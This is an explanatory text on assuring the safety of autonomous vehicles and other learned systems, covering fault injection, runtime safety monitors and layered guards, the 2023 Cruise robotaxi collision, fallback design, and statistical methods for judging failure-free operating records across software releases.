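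A tester can record how much a requirement is weakened as a number. Suppose the vehicle should produce 100 newtons of thrust, but a thruster fails and the thrust drops to 80. The vehicle misses the original requirement by 20 newtons but would exceed a weakened requirement of 70 by 10, so the requirement is weakened by 30 newtons. Chu and Garlan compared their method with an existing one in 100 randomly generated scenarios and report that theirs satisfied the requirements to a higher degree.

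They measured success by how well the vehicle met the minimum version. A system could score well while spending most of its life in a weakened state, so the company would also need a limit on how long the ideal version may stay suspended, and α can serve as that limit.

### Injecting faults

Testers have to disrupt a service to find out whether it meets such requirements. In *fault injection*, they deliberately introduce a fault and record what happens. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes each injected fault by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it is expected to cause. For the delivery vans, a test could delay every message by 40 seconds for 20 minutes, starting when the first van reaches a dark traffic signal. The expected hazard would be vans stuck in junctions. These details would let another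 tester repeat the test exactly.

Testers also need a systematic way to choose faults, since they tend to pick the ones they know. Bulusu sorts disturbances by three origins (accident, attack, or a mismatch between the software's model and the physical system), six layers from the physical process to the network, and three effects (wrong values, wrong timing, or an outdated model), which gives 54 combinations. Not all will make sense for every system, but a tester who has tried only accidental wrong values from sensors can see how much is still untested.

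Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, tested driving software with *hardware in the loop*, running it on the kind of computer a car would carry while a simulator supplied the road. One test fault made the system lose a share of its camera images. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car completed its manoeuvre.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
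| Following a vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Turning through a sharp bend | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

When overtaking, the software failed in almost half the runs at the highest rate of image loss. A team that tested only vehicle following might therefore overestimate how well it tolerates lost images. These figures show how performance falls as a fault gets worse, but they do not measure how quickly the car recovers when the images return.

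Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write such tests, which they estimate cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. About 89 per cent of its tests for this software compiled and ran, compared with 55 per cent from a model without this training. With 10 per cent of images lost, however, the success rate was 62.3 per cent in the generated overtaking tests and 54.6 per cent in those built by hand, so the generated tests overstated the success rate where the fault did the most damage. Generated tests are therefore better suited to searching for weaknesses than to deciding whether a system passes.

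*Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen, 2026) measures recovery in a simulated robot that follows a painted line on the floor. When the robot loses the line, it turns on the spot to look for it, and if this fails, it drives back to a saved position. In 119 episodes on three courses, it recovered in 86.6 per cent of cases, with a median time of 3.26 seconds. Despite the short median, the robot would not meet a requirement to recover within 10 seconds in at least 95 per cent of episodes, because it did not recover at all in 16 of the 119. If the episodes are independent, the true success rate probably lies between 79 and 92 per cent.

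The same approach works for software that doesn't control a vehicle. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) reports tests on a system that combines language models with a document search and other tools. The experimenters devised 23 faults, such as silently replacing the model that indexes the documents, and ran 100 trials of each, with and without each protective measure. They recorded how long the system took to detect the fault and to recover, how many components the failure reached, and what share of requests it affected. An operator could set a limit on each of these.

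Testers need to know when a fault begins to time the recovery, and in simulation they can control this. On a real vehicle the start may be unclear, for example when dirt gradually covers a lens. But field tests remain necessary, because requirements that held in simulation can fail on hardware, as happened in the debris-grasping tests that Farrell and colleagues describe. Where a failed test could hurt someone, engineers can work up to the real setting in stages. Farrell and colleagues also describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where the worst outcome of a collision is an explosion. Its engineers combined laboratory experiments with a simulated mine.

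A test of the whole service can keep the vehicles out of danger. The delivery company could leave its vans in a yard, have them send realistic requests for help, halve the number of operators on duty, and measure how the remaining operators cope as the queue grows.

### Testing for the unforeseen

A sceptical assessor could object that somebody had to think of each of these disturbances, so surviving any number of injected faults shows only that the system is robust.

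Generating tests automatically does not solve this problem. Campean and colleagues note that even methods that evolve test cases by computer cannot guarantee coverage of all possible scenarios. Chu and Garlan's 100 random scenarios vary the visibility, the working thrusters, the timing of failures and the positions of the vehicle and pipe. None includes a fishing net caught around the vehicle, because no one put nets into the program. Their adaptation method is similarly limited because it starts from a list of designated events, and an event missing from the list might not trigger it.

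The objection is correct about the claim that a system can cope with anything. No test can support that claim, and an assessor should reject it. But some narrower claims do not depend on predicting the particular event.

One approach is to test the service with disturbances that its designers have not seen, so that passing is evidence that they did not merely prepare for the test. An independent team assembles a large pool of disturbances, draws some at random and runs them without warning. If the service passes 59 out of 59 tests, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than 5 per cent of the pool, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

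It does not extend beyond the pool, however, and the pool contains only what the independent team thought of. Past incidents can add to it. *Compound AI System Reliability* draws on 150 incidents in working systems, some of which presumably surprised the people in charge. What withheld tests measure also depends on who has not seen them. Yuan and Kurdahi withheld 200 combinations of faults and driving scenarios from the language model that writes tests, so the results show how well that model generalises, not how well the driving software copes with surprises. Once the designers have studied a failure, that disturbance is no longer unforeseen, and the next version needs new withheld tests.

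Another approach is to require spare capacity and test the effect of a disturbance without specifying its cause. In the example of the dark traffic signals, ten operators could answer 20 requests a minute, and vans that asked for help at 10 per cent of signals sent about 17. If the company must be able to answer one and a half times the expected number of requests, it needs to handle 25 a minute, which takes 13 operators. A tester can send 25 artificial requests a minute without specifying whether they result from a power cut, a storm or a software error.

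This covers many causes, including unforeseen ones, as long as they produce extra requests and stay within the margin. Vans that requested help at 30 per cent of signals would still overwhelm 13 operators. The event may also remove the spare capacity, since a power cut like the one in San Francisco can affect the company's own facilities. Spare operators in the same building would then be of little use, so the requirement should also specify what they may not share with the other operators.

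The company can also limit the size of any loss. Suppose it divides its 500 vans into ten groups that share no network, control room or software release. A fault confined to one group can stop at most a tenth of the service, so even if that group is out for three hours, the loss is 18 full-service minutes. An assessor can check this without predicting what might disable a group, by examining the design for shared parts and then switching off one group to confirm that the other nine keep running.

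This approach depends less than the other two on imagining what could go wrong. But the limit holds only if the groups are really separate. Two networks may turn out to use the same cable, or two software releases may contain the same faulty map. A flood can reach all ten groups whatever their design. Separation also costs money, and running several software releases means assuring each of them.

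Physical limits are harder to defeat. A van that cannot exceed 15 kilometres per hour has at most a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 30, whatever causes a collision. The limit therefore reduces the harm even from errors that nobody has thought of, though it also slows deliveries. It does not help when a van has stopped across a tram line, because the danger then comes from the speed of the tram.

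## Designing the fallback and checking that it is safe

A *fallback* is what a system does when it cannot continue normally, and the stable state it aims for is its *minimal risk condition*. For most road vehicles, this means coming to a stop. The name is misleading. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016, which defines the term for vehicles, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not the lowest available. J3016 also explicitly excludes safety from its scope. An assessor who reads that a van "reaches a minimal risk condition" still has to find out where it stops and who might get hurt.

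### A monitor and a simple controller

Engineers cannot yet show that a learned driving component is safe in every situation, so they often propose surrounding it with simpler parts that they can check. The best-known design is *Simplex*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It uses a complex controller for normal operation and a simple one that does just enough to keep the system safe. A switch hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system back to safety. In the delivery van, a learned planner could drive, and a short conventional program could take over and brake. Engineers would then verify the braking program and the switch thoroughly, and would need less evidence about the planner.

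ASTM F3269 applies the same idea to unmanned aircraft with complex functions, and Bloomfield and colleagues adapted its architecture for learned components in TIGARS. The *safety monitor* watches the complex component and triggers the fallback. It resembles the managing system of a self-adaptive design but makes fewer decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues list three kinds of safety monitor.

An *environment monitor* looks for conditions in which the learned component is known to perform badly, such as heavy rain. It cannot help with an undiscovered weakness, such as a camera failing to detect people in rain capes on a dry day.

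A *health monitor* checks for signs of trouble inside the component, such as unusual activity in a neural network or a processor running out of capacity. But a network can be wrong even when its activity looks normal.

A *behaviour monitor* compares the component's inputs and outputs with fixed limits. It could reject any path that brings the van within a metre of a detected object, however the planner produced that path. But it cannot protect an object the van has not detected.

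### Whether the monitor can act in time

Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether there is a region of operation that is both safe and useful, and that engineers can describe and assure more easily than the learned component itself. They also ask whether the monitor can detect that the system is leaving this region early enough for the recovery function to act.

For a van approaching an obstacle, the region could be every combination of speed and distance that satisfies

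*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + 2

Here *d* is the clear distance ahead in metres, *v* is the speed, *a* is the braking rate, *t* is the total delay before the brakes take hold, and the 2 is a margin in metres. As in the earlier crossing example, the van travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the danger | 0.5 s | 5 m |
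| The switch hands over to the simple controller | 0.2 s | 2 m |
| The brakes take hold | 0.3 s | 3 m |
| The van brakes to a stop | 2.5 s | 12.5 m |
| Margin | | 2 m |
| Total | 3.5 s | 24.5 m |

If a monitor did not account for the delays and acted only when the van was 14.5 metres from the obstacle, the van would reach the obstacle at 8 metres per second.

The formula also shows how useful the region is. With 30 metres of visibility, the van can drive at about 41 kilometres per hour and still stop in time. If fog cuts visibility to 10 metres, the limit falls to 18 kilometres per hour. That speed may be acceptable for delivering parcels in a town, but not on a main road, where other drivers might run into the van from behind.

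A quick monitor is also more likely to react to false alarms. Bloomfield and colleagues describe laboratory tests of the TIGARS golf cart in which the software sometimes classified an object at a safe distance as too close. One such error triggered the brakes, and the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. The team proposed braking only after several consecutive brake signals.

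Suppose a monitor checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm in one image out of a thousand. If the van stops at every alarm, it stops for no reason every 100 seconds on average. Waiting for three alarms in a row delays the stop by 0.2 seconds, in which a van moving at 10 metres per second travels two metres. If the errors were independent, false stops would then occur about once in three years. Errors in successive images tend to cluster, so the real improvement would be smaller.

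The cart's monitor also relied on lidar to cover the camera's blind spot, but the lidar missed an obstacle there or measured the distance poorly. Neither this problem nor the forced full stop had appeared in the team's purely virtual tests, so engineers need to test a monitor on the real hardware too.

### Guards in layers

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for placing as little trust as possible in AI components. Engineers normally justify confidence in a critical part by understanding how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned components, and testing cannot make up for it. They would therefore have *guards* check the components' behaviour during operation.

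This works best if the guard needs no AI. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a certain volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system can then check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, however badly the learned controller behaves.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that cars are harder. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre keeps a safe distance from other road users, but it needs their positions, which usually come from learned perception. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, a guard that relies on the same software will approve a path that hits the pedestrian.

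The guard could instead use simpler sensing, as some automatic emergency brakes do. Engineers might then be able to assure it, but it would cover only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which involve forward collisions. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. They say they are "torn" between crude guards that engineers could assure and capable ones that they could not.

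They propose using both, in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station's control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system stops it if it exceeds those limits. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system makes shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, rarer.

In a car, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency guard, which cannot recognise boxes, would brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own learned perception could treat the box as an unknown obstacle and change lanes earlier. If this layer failed, the emergency guard could still brake.

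The argument is sound only for hazards that the last guard can detect and remedy, so it does not cover a collision from the side if that guard can only brake for obstacles ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a set of guards, each specialised for a narrow range of conditions, with an assured detector to choose between them. For example, one guard could combine radar with emergency braking in dense traffic, and another could combine cameras with speed control on highways. Several guards would cover more hazards than one, but the detector would be another part that could fail. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that checks and remedies add complexity and can introduce new hazards.

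### Why two guards may fail together

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of different guards. If each of two guards misses one danger in 10,000 and they fail independently, both miss the same danger only once in 100 million. But some situations are hard for any guard. Suppose one danger in a thousand is hard, each guard misses a tenth of the hard ones, and neither misses any others. Each guard still misses one in 10,000 overall. Both miss the same danger with probability

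0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

This failure rate is one in 100,000, a thousand times higher than the rate calculated by assuming independence. The second guard reduces the failure rate by a factor of ten instead of 10,000.

Experiments with conventional software have found gains of roughly this size. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a study of missile-detection programs written by different people, and another study used a programming competition with thousands of entrants. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from such experiments that adding a second, different program reduces failures by a factor of ten to a hundred on average. One explanation for why the gain isn't larger is that independent programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult, so they make similar mistakes. Likewise, two neural networks trained on different pictures of pedestrians could both miss someone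 lying in the road if neither set of pictures included such a person.

Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, because doing so would take as much testing as showing directly that joint failures are extremely rare. But they think engineers can justify modest confidence in independence. So different guards are still worth having, but the assurance case should not multiply their failure rates without evidence of independence.

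Retraining can also undo the benefit of having two different components. The TIGARS team trained a network to recognise attacks in computer traffic, then retrained it on more data. Its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously classified correctly. If a camera network catches obstacles that a lidar misses, retraining could improve the network's average performance and still make it miss some of those obstacles. The team did not observe this in a vehicle but could not rule it out.

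Two components can also disagree, and the system then has to select which to rely on. The golf cart measured distance with both a lidar and a stereo camera. It gave the lidar more weight and used the camera as a check. A third component would allow a majority vote, and voting designs can also reduce the test mileage developers need. However, all three components can still miss the same thing.

### Argus, a guard that keeps driving

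A guard can steer around a hazard as well as brake. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for end-to-end driving systems, which plan the path with a single learned model. A hazard monitor builds its own picture of the surroundings from the cameras, predicts movements over the next three seconds, and looks for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling in traffic. A takeover gate decides when the guard drives. With UniAD, one of the driving systems, the gate took control when four of the last five frames showed a risk of collision or of a missed stop signal, and gave it back after 20 frames without a hazard. While the guard is in control, a hazard mitigator plans a path around obstacles and sets the speed with a formula for following other traffic.

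Wang and colleagues tested Argus in a simulator with three driving systems. The table gives the results on 220 short routes, first without Argus and then with it. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations.

| Driving system | Routes completed without a violation | Driving score | Collisions per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 15% → 33% | 39 → 60 | 8.2 → 4.3 |
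| UniAD | 14% → 40% | 45 → 69 | 10.7 → 4.9 |
| VAD | 17% → 39% | 43 → 67 | 10.7 → 5.2 |

Argus also raised the score of Apollo, a driving system with separate perception and planning, from 37 to 61. REDriver, an earlier method that corrects Apollo's paths, raised it to 52.

Wang and colleagues report that Argus improved the driving score by an average of 150 per cent, but this figure is misleading. It averages a 54 per cent improvement on the short routes with a 247 per cent improvement on 20 long ones. On the long routes, scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100, and no system completed a route without a violation, so the 54 per cent figure is the better guide. The reported 64 per cent reduction in violations also averages both sets of routes. On the short routes, Argus prevented about half of the collisions.

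The monitor caught 94 per cent of the situations that needed a takeover, but more than a third of its takeovers were unnecessary. Unnecessary takeovers are less serious here than they would be with an emergency brake, because the mitigator can keep driving. Better perception alone would not solve the remaining problems. When Wang and colleagues gave Argus the exact positions of everything nearby, the cars still had about four collisions per kilometre. Their safety proof assumes accurate perception and prediction of movement, so either the predictions were often wrong or the proof does not cover those collisions.

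The monitor's speed is also a concern. It needed about 0.37 seconds to process each frame, which represents only 0.05 seconds of driving, so the simulation presumably paused while it ran. On a real road, four results at that rate would take about 1.5 seconds, and a car at 10 metres per second would travel 15 metres before the takeover. Most of the processing time goes into building the picture from the cameras, a step Wang and colleagues think they can speed up.

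The mitigator's formula has a similar problem because it uses a braking rate of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. At 10 metres per second, it gives a target gap of about 10 metres to a stationary obstacle, but the delivery van needs 12.5 metres for braking alone. Anyone who moved Argus to a real vehicle would have to change these settings and repeat the tests.

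### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while carrying out its fallback. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included General Motors and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The sequence of events is less open to doubt because it comes largely from the car's cameras and recorded data. Koopman relies on the same sequence, though he is far more critical of the car's design.

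The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the taxi's, where a human-driven Nissan hit her first.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead. The taxi is travelling at 18.4 miles per hour |
| −0.25 | The taxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its software registers a side impact |
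| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour |

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, but she landed at that moment, so there was no time to detect her first. When the taxi did command braking, it had already travelled more than four of the 6.55 metres. It could have gained over two seconds by reacting when the Nissan hit her, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

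However, Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

Exponent attributed this second movement to a wrong choice of fallback. The taxi's software had an inaccurate record of the woman's position, so it classified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the taxi was designed to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop on the spot. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software rejected that position because of an error in its map, and the taxi drove on to find another.

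Exponent found no hardware or software failure, according to Koopman. The software had misjudged the situation, and the fallback did what its designers had specified. The fallback also depended on the object tracking that had just lost the woman, so it shared a weakness with normal driving.

Two simpler mechanisms worked better. The taxi braked before the impact because it detected that something occupied the road ahead, even though it was no longer reliably tracking a pedestrian. Later, the comparison of wheel speeds stopped it without recognizing the person underneath. Koopman says it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's preference for simple guards, although the wheel check took four seconds to react after the taxi moved off.

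California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the department did so partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. In the suspension order, the department also wrote that the pullover manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused it.

### Analysing the fallback's own hazards

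Both fallbacks in Cruise's design make sense in some circumstances. After a scrape on a fast road, moving out of the lane reduces the risk of a second collision, but if a person is under the car, any movement is dangerous. The choice between the fallbacks is therefore safety-critical, and engineers should analyse its hazards as carefully as those of normal driving. They can apply the four kinds of unsafe control action in STPA to the command to pull over after a collision.

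| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car stays on a railway crossing after a light impact |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The car moves with a person underneath |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves before a remote operator has looked at the camera images |
| Too long or stopped too soon | The car keeps going although a wheel is slipping, or stops halfway across a cycle lane |

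The second and third rows describe what happened in San Francisco. A requirement based on them could be "After an impact, the vehicle must not move until a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath or touching it." Koopman similarly argues that the taxi should have needed at least permission from remote staff before moving. A tester could check the requirement by placing a dummy under a car.

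The first row is the difficult case, because a car on a railway crossing may not have time to wait for an operator, particularly if a fleet-wide stoppage has left hundreds of other cars waiting too. The requirement therefore needs an exception for places where staying is more dangerous than moving. The car must know where it is to apply this exception, and the taxi's map was wrong about that. Waiting is probably the better default on a city street with a limit of 25 miles per hour, because other drivers have a good chance of avoiding a stationary car. On a motorway, moving could be safer, so engineers should choose the default separately for each type of road.

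Engineers also need to check whether the fault that triggers a fallback could disable it. For the case where all sensors fail, Bloomfield and colleagues describe an "eyes closed" strategy in which the vehicle slows down and stops. From 10 metres per second, the van would travel 12.5 metres without sensor data before stopping. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, braking in a straight line would take it about 1.6 metres off its path, possibly into oncoming traffic. The fallback therefore needs a recent record of the road's shape to steer by, as well as working brakes.

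### Where stopping is not safe

Bloomfield and Rushby use a train that comes to a halt as their example of a safe failure. Other systems have no equivalent state.

An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. An airliner over an ocean may be three hours from the nearest runway, so its fallback must control the aircraft for that long and then land it. A small drone can land sooner, but not while it is over a crowd. An aircraft's fallback therefore has to do much more than a program that applies the brakes, which makes it harder to verify.

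For a medical device, the safe response can depend on the patient's treatment. If an infusion pump delivers a strong painkiller and its software detects a possible overdose, stopping is usually right. If the same pump delivers a drug that maintains the patient's blood pressure, stopping could be fatal within minutes, so it may be safer to continue at the last rate that a nurse confirmed and sound an alarm. The software has to select the fallback based on the drug recorded in the pump, so a wrong entry by the nurse could also lead to the wrong fallback.

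A software agent can always stop, but stopping may leave a task half finished. Suppose the delivery company's route-planning agent is moving parcels between 60 vans, and a monitor halts it after it has updated 30. Some parcels may now be on two vans' lists and others on none. A better design would prepare the whole plan first, switch all the vans to it together, and keep the old plan so the company can return to it. This does not work for irreversible actions, such as telling a customer that a medicine will arrive by noon. The agent should leave those until the new plan is in place, and the monitor has to check them before the agent acts.

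## Judging the evidence before and after a change

After developers have written the requirements, looked for hazards and designed a fallback, they still have to show that the system works. The most direct evidence is operation without failures. An assessor needs to know how much failure-free operation is needed to support a claim, and whether that evidence still counts after the next software release.

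Suppose a developer has to show that its cars travel at least 3.85 million kilometres between collisions on average.

### How far the cars must drive

If collisions happen at a constant rate, the number of collisions in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. Let *m* be the number of collisions expected in that distance from cars whose collision rate is exactly at the limit. The chance that they have no collision is e^(−*m*), and the chance that they have at most one is e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*). The developer has to drive far enough to bring the relevant chance down to 5 per cent.

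| Collisions during the test | *m* | Distance needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 11.5 million km |
| 1 | 4.74 | 18.3 million km |
| 2 | 6.30 | 24.2 million km |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that this kind of confidence describes how reliably the test rejects unsafe systems. At 95 per cent confidence, cars at or beyond the limit would pass at most one time in 20. This does not mean that a car that has passed has a 95 per cent probability of being safe.

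The developer also has to choose the row before the test starts. If it plans to drive 11.5 million kilometres but extends the test to 18.3 million after a collision, a car at the limit has two chances to pass and a 7.6 per cent probability of doing so.

The calculation assumes that the rate is constant and that each kilometre is independent of the others. The rate can differ between a quiet street and a busy junction, as long as the cars keep meeting both in the same proportions. Clustering is a more serious problem, because a thousand trips past the same roadworks are closer to one test than to a thousand. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that after very many tests, assuming independence can give the most optimistic answer consistent with the assessor's beliefs. If the assessor doubts independence, a long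 run without failures can eventually lower confidence, because it may mean that the tests are too similar. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds an exception for systems simple enough to contain no faults, such as some nuclear protection systems.

The test conditions must also represent the conditions in which the vehicles will later drive. Suppose collisions are ten times as frequent in snow, the developer tests only in summer, and 5 per cent of later driving is in snow. The collision rate in service will then be 45 per cent higher than in the test.

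Finally, the system must stay the same, which is the assumption that car developers break most often.

### When every release restarts the count

A fleet that drives 2 million kilometres a month needs almost six months to reach the target of 11.5 million. If the developer issues a new release every month and restarts the count each time, no release reaches the target. Two million kilometres without a collision support the original claim with only 40 per cent confidence, or a claim of 670,000 kilometres between collisions with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet six times as large would reach the target in about a month, but the developer would then be due to replace the version it had tested.

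Whether the count has to restart is disputed. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, report that IEC 61508, a general standard on functional safety, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how much less relevant it has become.

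Keeping the whole record is no better, because a combined record of both versions would hide the cases that retraining broke. The TIGARS team found that retraining can improve a network's average performance and still break cases it used to handle.

### Starting from what the assessor already knows

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor give old evidence partial weight. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test (the *prior*), then updates those probabilities with the results. But few assessors could defend a complete prior, and the answer depends heavily on it when a test produces no failures.

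*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor makes one main statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the cars meet the engineering goal". The goal is a rate ε that is stricter than the limit *p* the developer has to prove. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. That prior puts the assessor's confidence θ on cars that only just meet the goal, and the rest on cars that only just miss the limit. After a distance *n* without failures, the confidence that the cars meet the limit is at least

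θe^(−ε*n*) / (θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*))

For the limit of 3.85 million kilometres and a goal a hundred times stricter, the distances are as follows.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Collision-free distance needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20 million km |
| 50% | 11.5 million km |
| 90% | 2.9 million km |

An assessor with little prior confidence in the cars' safety requires more driving than the classical calculation does, while a confident one requires a quarter of the classical amount. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for deaths. To show that autonomous cars kill no more people per mile than American drivers did in 2013, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the cars meet a goal a hundred times better than that, and 476 million if the assessor starts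 out 10 per cent confident.

Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior confidence, and 90 per cent is a high figure to claim for a car that relies on learned perception. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety channels without machine learning could justify that figure. But such a channel would have to cover nearly all dangerous situations, and an emergency brake that detects only hazards ahead does not.

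The method also requires far more miles than others once deaths have occurred. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods using a record that includes 43 deaths and a limit 20 per cent below the human rate. This method needed 79 billion miles, while the others needed between 5 and 6.4 billion. Cars that met the goal would hardly ever kill anybody, so each death is strong evidence against the assessor's favourable belief.

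### Carrying evidence over to a new version

To reuse the old version's record, the assessor adds a statement about the change, such as "I am 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one". Zhao and colleagues calculate how much this statement supports the new version when the old one has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to prove the safety claim for the old version.

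| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One per cent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the distance required. At 80 per cent, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one needed from scratch, because the assessor strongly believed that the old version met the engineering goal but has only a comparison to go on for the new one. An assessor with independent grounds for believing that the new version also meets the goal should say so.

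A longer failure-free record for the old version does not always increase confidence in the new one. In one set of examples by Salako and colleagues, confidence in the new version peaks at about 500 million failure-free runs of the old one and then falls. Such a long record shows that the old version was extremely safe, which makes it harder to match. The assessor's statements do not rule out that the new version is bad in exactly the case where the old one was extremely safe, so the method has to allow for it.

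Salako and colleagues describe several grounds for claiming that a change has not made a system worse. The developer may have removed known defects, although repairs sometimes add new ones. The developer may have added an independent safety monitor and changed nothing else, in which case the new system should fail only where the old one did. The old system's record may also come from deliberately harder conditions. In each case, they would base confidence in the claim on how often similar changes have made systems worse. Retraining a perception network doesn't fit any of these cases well, because it can change the response to any image.

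*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to the same car in a different season. The car has driven through the winter, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, since adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios alone, confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in a thousand is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 from the winter raises it to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more from the summer would.

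This gain is modest, even though the case is easy because the change is from the harder season to the easier one and the software stays fixed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### Bootstrapping from a small fleet

A company can also make the smaller claim that its fleet will probably operate safely for the next year, rather than proving a failure rate for the whole life of a car. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how far ahead such a claim can extend. They start from the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous faults at all, assume the worst about everything else, and update on the operation so far. The result depends only on the ratio of future to past operation.

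| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence in no faults needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Suppose a company runs five delivery vans in a fenced industrial park for 24 months without a mishap, and the assessor began with 92 per cent confidence. The vans have accumulated 120 vehicle-months, which support another 600. Five vans would take ten years to use up those 600 vehicle-months. If the company instead adds ten vans a month, the growing fleet will use them up in about ten months. By then the vans will have produced more evidence, so the horizon keeps extending as long as there are no mishaps. If ten months is too short, the company can expand more slowly at first. Adding three vans a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months.

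The last row of the table shows the argument's limit. To make a claim about a hundred times as much operation as they have seen, assessors must already have almost all the confidence they are seeking.

The argument also holds only if the vans and the way the company uses them stay the same, and if past trips are a fair sample of future ones. A single mishap invalidates it, because it proves that the system had a fault. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions can hold for a crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, where the surroundings are simple and a plain safety monitor might have no faults. For cars sold to the public, they consider the method suitable only for a short early period. Frequent upgrades would be acceptable if the developer could convincingly show that none of them reduced safety, but Bishop and colleagues had not yet combined their method with the calculations for changed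 systems.

### Ways to get by with less driving

BMW claims that a *two-out-of-three* design reduces the data needed for validation by a factor of a hundred or more. Three separate channels evaluate the situation and the car follows the majority, so a dangerous error happens only if two channels are wrong at once. Developers then have to validate only a moderate failure rate for each channel.

For example, directly demonstrating a target of one hazardous event per ten million hours takes 30 million hours of testing. If each channel fails in a given hour with probability *q*, independently of the others, the probability that two fail in the same hour is about 3*q*². The target is then met if each channel fails no more than once in 5,500 hours, and demonstrating that takes about 16,000 hours of testing, less than a thousandth of the time needed for the direct demonstration.

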